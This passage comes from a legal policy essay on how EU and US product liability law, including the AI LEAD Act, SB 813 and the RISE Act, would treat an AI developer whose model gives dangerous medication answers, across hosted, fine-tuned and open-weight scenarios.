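In Europe the developer would argue that it had lost control of the model, because it could no longer freely supply an update, and that complying with the law had kept the defect in place. The second argument is reasonable for the weeks the developer spent waiting for permission. It fails if the developer did not apply until the end of July, or if it could have warned users or blocked questions about medicines without permission. A court might also ask why the developer kept offering the model, since the rule allowed it to switch the model off.

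In the United States, the developer could raise the preemption defence that protects manufacturers of generic drugs, without having to stop offering the model. The defence would be available only if a federal agency had approved the model, and a law that expressly preserved state claims would weaken it.

Her other claims would also be difficult. The model met the limit in January, so she would need evidence that a safer design was already reasonable then. The regulator's reasons for the June change might provide that evidence, for example if they rested on research published the previous autumn. A claim over the developer's failure to warn would be stronger, unless the approval also fixed the text on the user's screen.

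If the developer applied promptly, warned users and won on these points, a user injured because of the regulator's delay could go without compensation even though everybody followed the rules. Regulators could prevent some of these cases by letting developers tighten safeguards first and apply for approval afterwards, as American law allows brand-name drug manufacturers to do with warnings.

### If the developer could have updated the model but did not

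This is the easiest case for a European claimant. The developer controlled the model and knew about the risk by June, so it could not argue that the defect had appeared after release or that nobody could have discovered it. It could argue that five weeks was too short to build and test a fix, but that defence would be weak under strict liability. Anthropic also took only 19 days to restore Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier.

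Liability would be harder to assign if the user had reached the model through the website of a clinic that refused a June update and chose to stay on the January version. The developer could compare the clinic to an owner who does not install a patch. The comparison is imperfect because the developer was still running the old version on its own computers and could have retired it.

American law is less clear. If the developer said nothing, it would probably have broken the duty to warn in states that recognise one. If it displayed a clear warning about medicines but left the model unchanged, section 11 would help it, because the regulator had not ordered a recall.

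The claimant could reply that the developer distributed the product again in July, because it charged her for that month and ran the model for her then. The phrase "sale or distribution" in the AI LEAD Act allows this argument, though the bill would be clearer if it said how the phrase applies to a subscription. If a court accepted the argument, American law on hosted models would come close to the European rule.

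### If a customer fine-tuned the model

Suppose an online pharmacy fine-tunes the model on polite conversations with its customers, and the model's share of dangerous answers rises from 1.5% to 6%. The pharmacy does not repeat the safety tests, and the user gets her answer from its chatbot.

In Europe the pharmacy would probably be liable. It sells the chatbot under its own name, so it is the manufacturer even if its fine-tuning does not count as a substantial modification. It is uncertain whether it would. If courts borrowed the Commission's one-third rule of thumb from the AI Act, almost no fine-tuning would be substantial. Under the Directive's own test, quadrupling the dangerous answers clearly increases the danger, but the pharmacy might argue that the model's purpose had not changed.

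The developer might also be liable. If the pharmacy used the developer's own fine-tuning service, the developer arguably authorised the change, so the change was within its control. The model would also be a component of the pharmacy's chatbot, and the manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. The user could claim the full amount from either company, leaving the two to divide the cost.

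The AI LEAD Act would produce an odder result. It makes a company that deploys an AI system liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system in a way that alters its purpose, function, design or use and that the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A developer that sells fine-tuning has authorised it, so the pharmacy could ask the court to dismiss the bill's federal claim against it, as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. The pharmacy could do this even though it was the only company that could have tested the final chatbot. The user could probably still sue the pharmacy for negligence under state law.

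The bill excuses the developer from strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. If weak safety training made the model easy to damage, the modification was not the sole cause. The Future of Life Institute (2026) summarises a similar test in its model bill, which treats the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably". Researchers have known since 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer would struggle to argue that this result was unforeseeable.

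This gives developers a reason to test customers' versions before running them, or to stop offering fine-tuning. It also gives customers too little reason to be careful. A better rule would make whoever last changed the model responsible for repeating the safety tests, and hold the original developer liable for faults those tests could not have revealed.

### If the weights are open

Suppose instead that the developer published the weights in January, and that a small company downloaded them and built a health app.

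The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university published the model for research, it would owe the user nothing under the Directive, but the app company would be liable for the whole product, including the model. A business that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker claim to the exemption, because its release would be hard to call non-commercial. Some open-weight licences may also be too restrictive to count as open source.

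If the exemption does not apply, the court has to decide when the developer lost control. The developer could not change the copy on the app company's computer, which suggests it lost control in January. But it could still publish a corrected version, and the Directive counts the ability to supply updates as control. The developer would be safest if it published a fix in June and told users about it. If the app company ignored the fix, the app company would be responsible for the missing update.

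In the United States, the January date would help the developer more than in any of the hosted cases. The developer distributed the weights only once, so the user could not argue that it made a new sale each month. The duty to warn is also weaker because the developer may not know who downloaded the model, although it could put a notice on the download page. The user would have to show that a safer design, such as leaving certain material out of the training data, was reasonable in January. The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for open models, and removing a model's safeguards is the kind of change a developer should anticipate.

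When a model's weights are open, an injured person may have a claim only against a company that cannot pay. The AI LEAD Act allows a claim against the deployer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, but with open models the developer is often rich and the deployer small.

### Should approval protect the developer?

Most of these outcomes leave an approved developer open to lawsuits, so its supporters can fairly question the purpose of approval. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could face as many trials over one product as 3M did over the 8710, or more, because other users would ask about the same medicines as the hypothetical user.

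There are three good arguments for a legal shield. First, if the law forbids a developer to change its model, it seems unfair to punish the developer for leaving the model unchanged. Second, a shield would make costs more predictable, which matters most to small developers that cannot afford years of litigation. Third, where certification is voluntary, as in SB 813, developers need a reason to seek it, and without the legal defence they might gain little from paying someone to look for their faults.

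The Institute for Law & AI makes the opposing case in a commentary on regulation in California. It wants developers to ask what would make their systems safe, "not just what boxes they have to check". It responds to the worry about innovation by arguing that strict liability only makes developers pay for harm they cause, which they can afford if their systems do more good than harm.

That answer is incomplete, because a developer does not capture all the benefit its model provides. A developer that charges $20 for a subscription earns no more when its model helps someone spot a dangerous drug combination, but it may owe $1 million if the model misses one. Strict liability could therefore discourage some useful products, particularly free ones. But shielding developers from liability shifts the cost of the injury to the user, who knew least about the risk.

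A bigger objection is that approvals go out of date, as those based on the silica dust test did. If a certificate protected developers from liability for as long as it lasted, they would have a reason to lobby against better tests. Another problem is that developers choose and pay private certifiers, so a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one.

SB 813's timing rule would have dealt with part of this. The defence applied only if the model was certified at the time of the injury, so in the July example the developer would have lost this defence if the certifier had withdrawn the certificate in June. But if the certifier had given existing models until December, the developer could have done nothing for six months and kept its defence.

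Congress could also create a compensation fund, paid for by a levy on approved AI models. It created a similar fund for childhood vaccines in 1986, when lawsuits threatened the supply. It limited claims against the manufacturers but taxed each dose to compensate injured children. An AI fund could pay people like the user in the example without a trial over design. It would work best for common, moderate injuries.

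Neither lawsuits nor a small levy could cover the cost of a catastrophe. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without any need to prove a defect. But a company can pay no more than its assets and insurance cover. Most of the protection against the worst harms would have to come from the approval itself or some other control on release.

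### What disclosure duties change

Ramakrishnan, in a law journal article on AI and tort law, warns that fear of liability may stop developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody yet understands well. The Wisconsin case shows why a company might worry, because 3M would have had fewer damaging memos if it had tested its masks less. Ramakrishnan thinks courts and legislatures cannot fix this weakness by adjusting liability rules.

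A duty to disclose reduces the problem by making it risky for developers to keep quiet. Under the SAFE AI Act outline, they would have to report incidents or face civil penalties.

The Directive limits secrecy once a lawsuit has begun. A claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer gains little by avoiding research, because the defence that a defect was undiscoverable depends on what science could have shown.

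A legislature can also offer protection in return for disclosure. The RISE Act, another U.S. Senate bill from 2025, would give developers conditional immunity for errors that AI products make when professionals such as doctors use them. To qualify, a developer would have to publish how it trained and tested the model, the model's known faults and the instructions that shape its behaviour. VentureBeat reports that the developer would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or failed to update these documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw. A doctor who used the product would remain liable to the patient.

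The RISE Act would not affect the July example, because the user asked the model herself. If her doctor had asked, the developer could have avoided liability by publishing in June that the model made mistakes about medicines, even if it never corrected them. Publishing a fault helps a doctor who reads the document and has time to check the answer. For everyone else, immunity should depend on correcting the fault as well.

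Disclosure makes a limited shield from liability easier to defend, because the regulator is less likely to have approved a model without knowing about its risks. A sensible shield would cover only risks that the developer had reported before the injury, and only while it was waiting for permission to fix them and had warned its users. In the first variation, a developer that applied for permission on 1 June and warned users that day would be protected in July, and a fund would compensate the injured user. A developer that had seen the dangerous answers in March and not disclosed them would not be protected.
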